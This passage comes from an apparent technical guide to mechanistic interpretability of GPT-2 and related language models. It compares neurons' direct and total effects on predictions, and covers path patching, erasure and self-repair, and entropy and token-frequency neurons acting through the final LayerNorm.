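The score that uses the increase in probability includes the existing stream, but it favours neurons in the deepest layers. Raising a token from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 0.09 percentage points of probability and 2.3 in log probability, while raising it from 30% to 50% adds 20 points and only 0.5 in log probability. The researchers moved in 60 equal steps from the vector that enters the first layer to the final vector and recorded the correct token's probability at each step. Log probability rose fairly steadily over the first 40 steps, while most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. In Llama-7B, the neurons selected by the probability score came from layers 23 to 31, and those selected by the log-probability score came from layers 17 to 31. GPT-2 Large showed a similar pattern.

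These results support using log probability, but its lead over the runner-up in GPT-2 Large is small, at 3.4% against 3.6%. Yu and Ananiadou consider the runner-up similar to direct logit attribution, so this simpler calculation seems to find neurons that are nearly as important. Scores that take the correct token into account differ much more from those that use only activation or length.

The test also measures a total effect. Because the researchers chose and removed neurons on the same sentence, it doesn't show whether those neurons help with other sentences. They also counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 on more than half the sentences for each type of answer, which gives some idea. In GPT-2 Large the number ranged from 48 for languages to 137 for months, so some neurons are useful across a whole category, but many matter only for particular sentences.

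Neuron 3771 in layer 29 of GPT-2 Large shows what such a shared neuron can look like. The tokens it promotes most include "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Norway". It can help the model answer with a country rather than another kind of word, but it may do little to pick the right country. A ranking by mean effect would count the neuron's whole contribution, while one that compares the correct country with the best wrong country would count much less of it.

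Yu and Ananiadou also added up the log-probability scores of all feed-forward neurons, which gives a rough picture of how much neurons lower the correct token's score. In GPT-2 Large, on questions about capitals, the positive scores came to 69.4 but the total over all neurons was 1.9, so the negative scores cancelled about 97% of the positive ones. The top 100 neurons contributed 4.6, which is more than the total but less than 7% of the positive sum. The rest of the positive sum came from a very large number of neurons with small scores, many of which may be accidental.

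Removing more neurons had a much larger effect. When the researchers zeroed the top 100 feed-forward neurons and the top 200 comparable units in attention layers for each sentence, the correct token's probability in GPT-2 Large fell by about 99%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by well under 1%, so the damage depended on which neurons were removed. However, the random neurons weren't matched to the chosen ones for activity, and a matched comparison might have made the scores look less selective.

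### What Transformer Debugger automates

In March 2024, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a tool that performs much of this analysis one prompt at a time. In *Transformer Debugger*, Mossing, Bills and colleagues describe it as a way to investigate particular behaviours of small language models before writing any code. A user might ask why GPT-2 Small outputs one token instead of another, or why an attention head attends to a certain word.

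For a question about two tokens, the tool finds the neurons, attention heads and learned features that contribute to the choice between them. It shows automatically written explanations of what activates each component and traces the connections between components. The user can then change a component while the model runs and see how the output changes, which allows them to compare a neuron's direct effect with its total effect.

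The tool calculates direct effects with gradients. It starts from a quantity computed from the logits, such as the difference between two tokens' logits, and finds its gradient with respect to the final residual stream. It then takes the dot product of this gradient with the vector a neuron writes. If the LayerNorm scale is held fixed, this gives the same result for a logit difference as the formula. The calculation can also start from the activation of a neuron or attention head, to measure how much earlier components contribute to that activation.

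According to the documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the release also includes software for running GPT-2 models, a browser-based viewer with a page for each component, and collections of the texts that activate each component most. The demonstration videos concentrate on attention heads, using GPT-2 Small and sentences like the "John and Mary" prompts, where the model has to predict the right name. In the directory's May 2025 record, the last code change is dated June 2024.

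Transformer Debugger requires the user to supply the prompt and choose the tokens to compare, so it doesn't replace a search of running text. Nanda's comparison would also require a separate list ranked by direct effect, because the tool's text collections rank examples by activation. The tool is more useful after a search, for examining how each shortlisted neuron contributes to a particular prediction.

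## What later layers do with the neuron's output

A neuron's output vector remains a term in the final sum, and the neuron's direct effect is that term's contribution to the correct token's score. Later layers also receive the vector, and their outputs may reinforce or oppose it. Even if they cancelled it completely, the neuron's direct effect would not change, because the formula would count the cancellation as a negative effect of the later layers.

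The number of attention heads and neurons that can respond to a neuron's output depends on the neuron's layer. In GPT-2 Small, 132 heads and 33,792 neurons come after a neuron in layer 0, but only 12 heads and 3,072 neurons come after one in layer 10, and none come after one in layer 11. For a neuron in any layer before the last, the direct and total effects may differ greatly, and only an experiment can show by how much.

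### Patching only the direct route

Ordinary activation patching, which Miller and Neo used on the " an" neuron, changes an activation and lets every later layer respond. Path patching changes a component's output along one chosen route and leaves all other routes as they were. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it in a study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name in sentences like the "John and Mary" prompts. For a neuron's direct route to the logits, the steps are:

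1. Run the model on the original text. Store the final residual stream **r** and the neuron's activation *a*.
2. Run it on a comparison text and store the neuron's activation there, *a*′.
3. In the original run's final stream, replace the neuron's term *a***w** with *a*′**w**. The new stream is **r** + (*a*′ − *a*)**w**.
4. Apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the new stream, and compare the logits with the original ones.

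Later heads and neurons don't receive the changed activation, so their outputs stay the same. Path patching on this route differs from direct logit attribution only in step 4, which recalculates the LayerNorm scale instead of holding it fixed. It also takes little compute, because no attention or feed-forward layer has to run again after the first two steps.

The opposite experiment measures the indirect effect. The later layers receive *a*′, but the neuron's own term in the final sum stays at *a***w**.

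Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. Their score was the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones, and it averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

The comparison text changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any ending valid. A component that normally helps compare the years will then favour endings that are too early for the original sentence. If patching the component lowers the score, the component matters on that route.

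They began with whole layers and found that feed-forward layers 8 to 11 contributed most. For three of these, they compared the direct route with the routes through later feed-forward layers:

| Feed-forward layer | Fall in performance, direct route patched | Fall in performance, indirect routes patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

The balance between direct and indirect effects shifts over three layers. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 Small, yet most of its contribution passes through layers 9, 10 and 11, so a search by direct effect alone would underestimate its neurons' contribution to this task. The two columns need not add up to a layer's total effect, because the score uses probabilities rather than logits.

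### The greater-than neurons

Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct route of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons, one at a time. Most made almost no difference. For the neurons that made the most difference, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding and scaled the result by the neuron's activation in each sentence. This showed which end years' scores the neuron raised or lowered for each start year.

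No single neuron computed "greater than". Hanna and colleagues point out that none could, because the start year changes a neuron's activation but not its output weights. If a neuron raises "50" twice as much as "40", it does so whether the war began in 1732 or 1745, even though the war could have ended in 1740 only in the first case.

The most important neurons each had a partial pattern. One raised the scores of later end years whatever the start year was. Another contributed nothing for start years between about 10 and 50, but had a distinct pattern for all others. A third lowered the scores of all end years when the start year fell in roughly the last ten years of the century, where few end years are valid.

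When the researchers added up the contributions of the top ten neurons, they got a rough version of "greater than". With the top 100 or 200, the boundary between valid and invalid years became sharper.

A simplified example shows how fixed vectors can add up to a comparison. Suppose the only possible endings are 20, 50 and 80, and three neurons work as follows:

- Neuron A adds 2 to the logit of "80" and is always active.
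- Neuron B adds 2 to the logit of "50" and is active only if the start year is below 50.
- Neuron C adds 2 to the logit of "20" and is active only if the start year is below 20.

With a start year of 10, all three endings gain 2 logits. With a start year of 30, only "50" and "80" do, and with a start year of 60, only "80" does. The sum of the neurons' outputs is correct in each case, even though each neuron promotes only one number.

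A search of running text could find all three neurons, since each raises the correct token in some sentences. But it would list them as neurons for particular numbers, without showing that they make a comparison together. Tests that remove one neuron at a time have the same problem.

The study also provides a check on the direct-effect calculation. For the top three neurons, path patching and the calculation from the output weights gave essentially the same pattern of raised and lowered years, differing only in magnitude. Patching the top ten together gave the same result as patching them separately and adding the changes. In this case, recalculating LayerNorm did not alter the conclusions. But the test covered only ten neurons in the second-to-last layer, chosen for one task, and path patching deliberately excludes anything that layer 11 does in response to them.

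### A neuron that adds 2 and a layer that removes 1.5

In an invented example, the correct next token is " tea". A neuron adds 2 to the token's logit, and a later layer subtracts 1.5. Direct logit attribution correctly gives the neuron +2 and the later layer −1.5, but these figures don't show how much the logit would fall if the neuron were switched off. That depends on how much of the later layer's reduction is a response to the neuron's output.

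The table compares two possible reasons with a third case, in which the later layer contributes only after the neuron is removed. The logits include only the contributions of the neuron and the later layer, and the LayerNorm scale is fixed.

| What the later layer responds to | Its effect with the neuron on | Its effect with the neuron off | Logit with the neuron on | Logit with the neuron off | Neuron's total effect |
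|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something else in the text | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | +2 |
| The neuron's vector | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| The neuron's absence | 0 | +1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The neuron's direct effect is +2 logits in every row. In the first row, the neuron doesn't cause the later layer's opposition. For example, an earlier attention head might have activated both the neuron and the later layer. Removing the neuron therefore lowers the correct token's logit by the full 2.

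The second row is an example of erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. Removing the neuron also removes the later component's cancelling output, which Rushing and Nanda (2024) call "anti-erasure" in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They use the term erasure only when the earlier component causes the later one's negative output, so the first row wouldn't qualify.

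In the third row, the later layer acts as a backup. It contributes nothing in the normal run but restores most of the lost score when the neuron is off. Researchers use "self-repair" for any response by later components that compensates for a removal, so the term covers both the second and third rows.

Measuring the total effect distinguishes the first row from the other two, but not the second from the third. Distinguishing those two requires recording the later layer's own direct effect in both runs. That effect goes from −1.5 to 0 under erasure, and from 0 to +1.5 with a backup.

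### Outputs that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small model with the same general design as GPT-2 but only four layers. They measured how much of a component's output was still present at later points in the residual stream, using the following ratio:

share present = (stream · output) / (output · output)

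A ratio of 1 means the stream still contains the whole output, and 0 means nothing is left in that direction. The researchers calculated the ratio for every attention head and feed-forward layer on 300 samples of text. For head 2 in layer 0, it rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and dropped close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the output in the median case.

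To test whether these six heads were responding to the first head, the researchers subtracted its output from the information the six heads copy and left everything else unchanged. The share of the first head's output still present after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on that output, as in the second row of the table.

Erasure also appeared in the direct effects. At every position in 30 texts, Janiak and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of the model's two highest-ranked tokens. They calculated how much the first head contributed to this difference, and how much the part of the six heads' output that depended on the first head contributed. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of the contribution that direct logit attribution assigned to the first head.

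They then wrote four prompts to exploit this. In one, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts " bottom". Direct logit attribution attributes a large share of the model's preference for " bottom" over " top" to the first head. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same. The head also seemed to favour " bottom" in the 300 unrelated texts they tried. Four other heads with high direct effects lost much of their apparent contribution under the same test.

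This head's figure would probably have been much lower against a mean baseline, since the head wrote about the same amount towards " bottom" in every text. A mean baseline wouldn't help when an output varies with the text and later layers then erase it. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution.

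The study examined one attention head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can make a direct effect misleading, but not how often this happens to neurons in GPT-2. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern across whole layers. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse the output of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was about −0.2. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern.

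This is mildly reassuring for GPT-2, but later layers could still erase the output of individual neurons. Suppose a neuron's vector accounts for 1% of the squared length of its layer's output, and the next layer cancels that vector completely. If the two layers' outputs are equally long and otherwise unrelated, the cosine similarity between them is only −0.01.

### What happens when something is removed

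McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the change in the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though the removal also deprived later layers of information they may need. McGrath and colleagues found two reasons. After they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. In one example, they removed layer 18 and layer 20 took over part of its role. Late feed-forward layers, which tended to lower the top token's logit, also lowered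 it less once the layer that promoted the token was gone.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would have a total effect of 0.6. The first layers, by contrast, had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Direct effects therefore overestimated the importance of the middle layers and greatly underestimated that of the early layers.

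Wang and colleagues saw similar backup behaviour among attention heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout might cause it. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model, which could train the rest to compensate. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. It could still contribute in GPT-2, whose design includes it.

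**Single heads in ordinary text.** Rushing and Nanda worked with smaller components and measured the logit of the correct next token, which makes their results more relevant to neuron searches. They removed individual attention heads from several Pythia models, GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they used 1 million tokens of text from the Pile. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

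self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair at the 2% of positions where each had its largest direct effect.

The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between positions. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head with a positive direct effect raised the correct token's logit. For some heads, the direct effect at a position was not clearly related to how much removing the head there changed the correct token's logit. An average ratio for a component, such as "70% repaired", would therefore be a poor guide to any particular prediction.

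Some of this repair required no response from any later layer. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which lowers the LayerNorm scale and magnifies everything that remains. If *S* is the original scale and *S*′ the new one, and no later layer responds, then

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 14 above the average logit, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.28 because of the 2% change in scale, which offsets more than half of the 0.51 that the second term subtracts for the loss of the head's direct effect. The logit therefore falls by only 0.23.

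In many layers, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they included only positions with large direct effects and clipped each percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these limits, a few positions with tiny direct effects dominated the average. LayerNorm's contribution often exceeded the whole direct effect, and they note that the 30% could partly reflect how often this happened.

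The effect on the LayerNorm scale also depends on how the output is removed. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. Replacing the head's output with zeros lowered the scale at every position they examined. Using its average output lowered the scale at 98.75% of positions, and using its output on unrelated text lowered it at 90.66%. They suggest avoiding replacement with zeros, holding LayerNorm fixed, or using path patching.

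In the same study, Rushing and Nanda removed head 11 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and measured how the direct effect of each of the 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward layer changed. The neurons that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less once the head was gone. The direct effects of roughly 60% of the layer's neurons hardly changed, and the rest changed by small amounts that partly cancelled each other.

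Different neurons compensated at different positions. When the researchers removed a head from Pythia-160M, each neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators at no more than 16% of the positions they checked. They suggest that suppression neurons may explain this, since each lowers the scores of its own set of tokens. Because the compensating neurons vary, one can't list them once for a model and then allow for them in every test.

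In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the response to removing a neuron is fixed and there all along, rather than a repair that starts when the model detects damage. They studied four models newer than GPT-2, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of simply removing the neurons.

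As the main neurons' signal grew weaker, the contributions of later components changed along roughly straight lines. If these components were backups that switch on when needed, their contributions should have stayed flat at first and then risen. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those changed in the opposite direction to the main neurons. Many already lowered the correct answer's score in the normal run, and this effect shrank as the main neurons' signal weakened, which matches the second row of the table rather than the third.

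This is the closest evidence on single neurons, but it covers one task at one position. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for neurons in general. They tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the names task. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven worked against the heads that promote the correct name.

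Ahmad and colleagues found that changes in the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures needn't conflict, because swapping a neuron's activation for its value in a nearly identical sentence probably changes the length of the residual stream vector much less than removing a whole attention head's contribution.

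*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) adds a reason to keep erasure and backup separate. It compares removing a group of attention heads with hiding their output from only selected later heads. Later heads that act as backups contributed more after the removal, but their contribution barely changed when the output was hidden from them. Heads that suppress a token promoted by earlier heads increased their direct contribution when the output was hidden from them. It therefore seems that suppression depends on the earlier heads' output itself, while the backups respond to wider changes in the computation.

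None of these studies removed single neurons from GPT-2 on ordinary text and compared their direct and total effects. Rushing and Nanda found that the last feed-forward layer responds when attention heads are removed, so some neurons in GPT-2's middle and later layers probably have smaller total effects than the formula suggests. The typical size of this difference for a neuron is unknown.

### When the direct and total effects disagree

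If removing a neuron with a large direct effect changes little, the direct effect is still real, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 relies on the neuron for the prediction.

It also doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant. In the third row of the " tea" table, the neuron supplies the full 2 logits in the normal run, and the backup contributes only during the experiment. In the second row, the neuron and the later layer together never supply more than 0.5 logits. Both neurons have the same direct and total effects, but the neuron's full contribution reaches the output only in the third row. McGrath and colleagues raise the same difficulty, asking whether to credit a prediction to the component that made it in the intact model or to those that would have compensated.

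The reverse result, a small direct effect and a large total effect, usually means that the neuron supplies information that later layers use. In an example outside GPT-2, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) selected 4,587 neurons with large total effects on addition problems, then path patched the direct route of each one. About 700 of them were enough to produce 80% of the group's direct effect, and most of the neurons with the largest direct effects were in roughly the last third of the model. A search by direct effect would have missed many of the others, even though changing them affected the answers.

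A less interesting possibility is that the neuron acts through the LayerNorm scale, as entropy neurons do. It is also possible that the replacement activation put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In that case, the total effect measures damage to later computations rather than anything the neuron normally does. Using a replacement activation from ordinary text makes this less likely, and doing the same to randomly chosen, comparable neurons shows how much disruption to expect.

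Matching averages can also mislead, because a neuron's direct and total effects can have the same average while differing at every position. For example, a neuron might have a direct effect of 1 logit at every position. If later layers reinforce it to a total effect of 2 logits at half the positions and cancel it to 0 at the other half, both averages are 1 logit.

### An order for testing a candidate

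Measuring the total effect of every neuron would take too long. On the graphics card assumed in the earlier estimate, rerunning the later layers of GPT-2 Small for all 36,864 neurons over 10 million tokens would take about two months of continuous computation. Doing so for a shortlist of 100 would take between four and five hours. It therefore makes sense to use the direct effect to find candidates and the slower tests to examine them:

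1. Choose the positions and the replacement activation before testing. The positions should come from documents that the search didn't use, and should include some where the neuron is active but its favoured token doesn't follow. The neuron's average activation, or its activation in unrelated text, is a better replacement than zero.
2. Patch only the direct route and recalculate the final LayerNorm. If the result differs much from the formula with the same replacement activation, the change in scale is responsible.
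3. Make the same replacement at the same position, but let all later layers respond. This gives the total effect. Changing the neuron at every position at once would mix in its effects on earlier positions, which attention heads can carry forward. For a neuron in the last layer, this step repeats the previous one.
4. Subtract the direct effect from the total effect at each position, and look at the spread of the differences as well as their average.
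5. Where the two effects disagree, calculate the direct effect of every later head and neuron in both runs. Opposition that shrinks points to erasure, and a new positive contribution points to a backup.
6. Hide the neuron's vector from the later component that changed most, and leave it in place for everything else. If the component still changes as it did in step 5, it is responding to the neuron's vector itself. If it doesn't, the response probably passes through other components in between.
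7. Move the neuron's activation towards the replacement value in several steps. A later component that changes steadily was probably responding to the neuron in the normal run too, while one that changes only near the end may be a true backup.
8. Remove the neuron together with others that promote the same token. If removing either of two neurons costs 0.5 logits but removing both costs 3, each was covering for the other, and testing them separately would have made both look almost irrelevant.

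## What the final LayerNorm hides from the calculation

The direct-effect formula holds the LayerNorm scale fixed at its value from the original run, although the neuron's vector helps determine that scale. If the vector's dot product with every token's vector is close to zero, the estimated effect will be close to zero too, even though the neuron can change every token's logit through the scale.

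### A long vector that favours no token

Suppose the final stream in GPT-2 Small has a scale of 12. The scale is the standard deviation of the stream's 768 entries, so the centred stream has a length of 12 × √768, or about 333. A neuron adds a vector of length 152, at right angles to the stream and to every token's vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is about 366, so the scale rises to 13.2. LayerNorm divides by the scale, which is now 10% larger, so every logit shrinks by about 9%.

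A bigger change makes the effect easier to see. In this invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a neuron doubles the scale:

| Token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " tea" | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| " coffee" | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| " soup" | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The tokens stay in the same order, but the probability is spread more evenly among them, which raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83. The log probability of the correct token falls by 0.26 if that token is " tea" and rises by 1.74 if it is " soup". The formula still gives the neuron a direct effect of zero on all three tokens.

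Whether this helps depends on how well the original probabilities matched the text. If they were exactly right, flattening them would make the predictions worse on average. But if " tea" were correct only 60% of the time, " coffee" 30% and " soup" 10%, the flatter probabilities would raise the correct token's log probability by an average of 0.24.

The example leaves out the constant that LayerNorm's bias adds to each token's logit. This constant doesn't shrink with the rest of the logit, so in GPT-2 a change of scale can reverse the ranking of two tokens whose logits are nearly equal.

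### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that work this way while studying neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so they expected these neurons to be important. Most were fairly uninteresting, active mainly at the token that marks the beginning of a text. The exception was neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer of one of their retrained copies of GPT-2 Medium. It had the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its effects on the logits varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's.

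The researchers fixed this neuron's activation at different values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the LayerNorm scale and the entropy of the predictions, but mostly left the correct token's rank unchanged. They compared this to raising the temperature, the number that divides all the logits when a model generates text. The loss (the average negative log probability of the correct token) rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

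They called this an entropy neuron and also found one with the opposite effect, neuron 2882 in layer 22. The two neurons' output weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Increasing the activation of neuron 2882 lowered both the scale and the entropy. Adding a vector can shorten the residual stream only if the rest of the stream already points partly the other way, so the effect of such a neuron depends on the rest of the stream. Some of neuron 2882's effect may also be indirect, because layer 23 comes after it.

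Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that setting the activations to fixed values didn't show that the model uses these neurons to express uncertainty in ordinary text. They also found that making the entropy neuron more active sometimes lowered the entropy. Their neuron numbers apply only to their retrained copy. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues identified neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 in the last layer as the strongest examples.

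### Separating the scale from the logits

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested entropy neurons at their natural activations. They replaced the activation of a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with its average and measured the change in loss in two ways:

1. They recalculated the LayerNorm scale from the new stream, which gives the neuron's total effect.
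2. They kept the scale from the original run, which leaves only the neuron's effect through its dot products with the tokens.

If the loss changes by 0.010 when the final LayerNorm's scale can change and by 0.002 when the scale is held fixed, about 80% of the neuron's effect depends on the scale. Stolfo and colleagues call the fixed-scale measurement the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues use the same term for an effect that includes the change in scale, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

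Over 25,600 tokens of web text, holding the final LayerNorm's scale fixed did not significantly change the measured effect of 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of their effect. The scale accounted for around 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. These figures use the average absolute change in loss, so they don't measure how much the neurons improved the predictions.

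The result for random neurons is good evidence that holding the LayerNorm scale fixed is usually safe in the last layer. Changes in the scale matter mainly for a small group of neurons that are easy to recognise from their weights.

### Directions that barely affect the logits

A long vector can leave the 50,257 logits almost unchanged, which is surprising because the stream has only 768 dimensions and GPT-2 could use all of them to distinguish tokens. To see how, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This gives 768 perpendicular directions in the stream, each with a singular value that measures how much a step of fixed length in that direction changes the logits overall.

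In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to near zero at around the 755th direction. The last dozen directions are therefore effectively a null space, where a neuron can write almost anything without directly changing the logits. All six entropy neurons wrote almost entirely in these directions. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output weights in the null space also had the largest share of their effect through the LayerNorm scale.

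Dropout may help create this null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M, identical except that one was trained with dropout. That version had lower singular values, especially for about the last ten. They suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions little used. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, which might explain why its entropy neurons depend so strongly on the scale. But Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

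### A neuron that hedges

Stolfo and colleagues tested an entropy neuron, neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, by capping its activation at its average. This slightly improved predictions that were already correct but greatly increased the loss at some positions where GPT-2 was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss.

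Repeated text is a common source of high confidence. GPT-2 has attention heads called induction heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and held neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70% during the second copy, and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions of six tokens.

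The induction heads help activate the neuron. When the researchers made one of these heads attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation fell significantly. Doing the same to two more heads brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. The neuron therefore seems to suppress a prediction that the same heads promote. This can be useful because, after "Mr. Smith" appears in a text, a different name might follow the next "Mr."

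The effect varies between entropy neurons. Holding neurons 584 and 2123 in the same layer at their earlier averages slightly raised the entropy instead. A neuron's large weights and small effect on the logits suggest that it works through the LayerNorm scale, but they don't show whether it will raise or lower the model's confidence on a given text.

### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives little indication of the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token in proportion to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move GPT-2's predictions towards or away from these frequencies. These token frequency neurons change each token's logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. For example, if a neuron adds 0.1 for each unit of natural log frequency, a token 1,000 times as common as another gains about 0.69 logits relative to it.

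To find neurons that work mainly by making common tokens more or less likely, the researchers calculated the log frequency of every token and subtracted the average, which gave a pattern of logits that favours common tokens. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once normally and once while keeping the amount of this pattern in the logits unchanged. A neuron was of this kind if the second replacement affected the loss much less than the first.

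The main results come from Pythia-410M, whose training text is public. Neuron 417 in layer 23 lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Unexpectedly, this brings the predictions closer to the true token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

For GPT-2 Small, the researchers estimated token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They found neurons for which about 60% of the effect on the loss passed through the frequency pattern. However, entropy neurons influenced how closely the model's predictions matched the token frequencies much more, so the frequency neurons may matter less in this model.

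Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency neurons act directly on the logits, so the direct-effect formula includes their contribution, but that contribution can be misinterpreted. Most tokens in running text are common, while most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so a neuron that promotes all common tokens will score well at most positions when the search subtracts the vocabulary average. Shuffling the correct tokens reveals much of this effect. The score can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a neuron like number 417 may improve the predictions while lowering the correct token's logit most of the time.

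### Adding the scale to a search

A search that holds the final LayerNorm's scale fixed will rank entropy neurons near the bottom, even if they significantly raise the correct token's probability. Measuring log probability instead of logits doesn't solve this, because the neurons still appear to change nothing while the scale is fixed.

Recalculating the scale without a neuron takes little extra work. If **r** is the final residual stream and **w** is the neuron's vector of output weights, both with their means subtracted, and *a* is its activation, then in GPT-2 Small

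(scale without the neuron)² = σ² − (2*a*(**r** · **w**) − *a*²(**w** · **w**)) / 768

The dot product of **w** with itself never changes, so the search needs only one new dot product per neuron at each position. This roughly doubles the computation needed for the direct effect. The result still leaves out how later layers respond to the neuron, so it is most informative for neurons in the last layer.

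The effect of a small change in scale on the correct token's log probability is approximately

gain ≈ fractional rise in scale × (average logit weighted by probability − correct token's logit)

where the logits leave out the constant from LayerNorm's bias. In the three-token example, the weighted average without the neuron is 3.70. A 1% rise in scale would therefore lower the log probability of " tea" by about 0.003 if it were correct, or raise that of " soup" by about 0.037. For a larger change, the search would need to recalculate the probabilities.

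Ranking neurons by the correct token's logit would still be misleading after this correction. In the same example, doubling the scale lowers the logit of " tea" from 4 to 2 and leaves the logit of " soup", the correct token, at 0. The neuron therefore makes " soup" much more probable without raising its logit.

A quicker alternative is to search for entropy neurons separately. Baroni and colleagues divided the length of each last-layer neuron's output weights by the variance of its effects on the tokens, after adjusting for the lengths of the vectors. A high ratio means the neuron writes a long vector with little direct effect on any token. This method finds candidate neurons without running the model, but it can't show whether they are active where GPT-2 is overconfident.

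The scale can also distort the figures for ordinary neurons, as it did for the attention heads that Rushing and Nanda removed. Comparing the correct token with a rival token doesn't prevent this when the gap between their logits is large. If a neuron contributes 0.1 to a gap of 10 logits, and removing it lowers the scale by 1%, the remaining gap of 9.9 grows back to 10.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

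Another way to avoid the problem is to study a version of GPT-2 in which LayerNorm's divisor never changes. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made one from GPT-2 Small by replacing the divisor with a fixed average. Replacing every divisor at once damaged the model irreparably, so he replaced them one at a time and continued training so that the weights could adapt. The divisor tends to be much larger at the first position and at tokens that mark the end of a text, so those positions needed a separate average until near the end of training.

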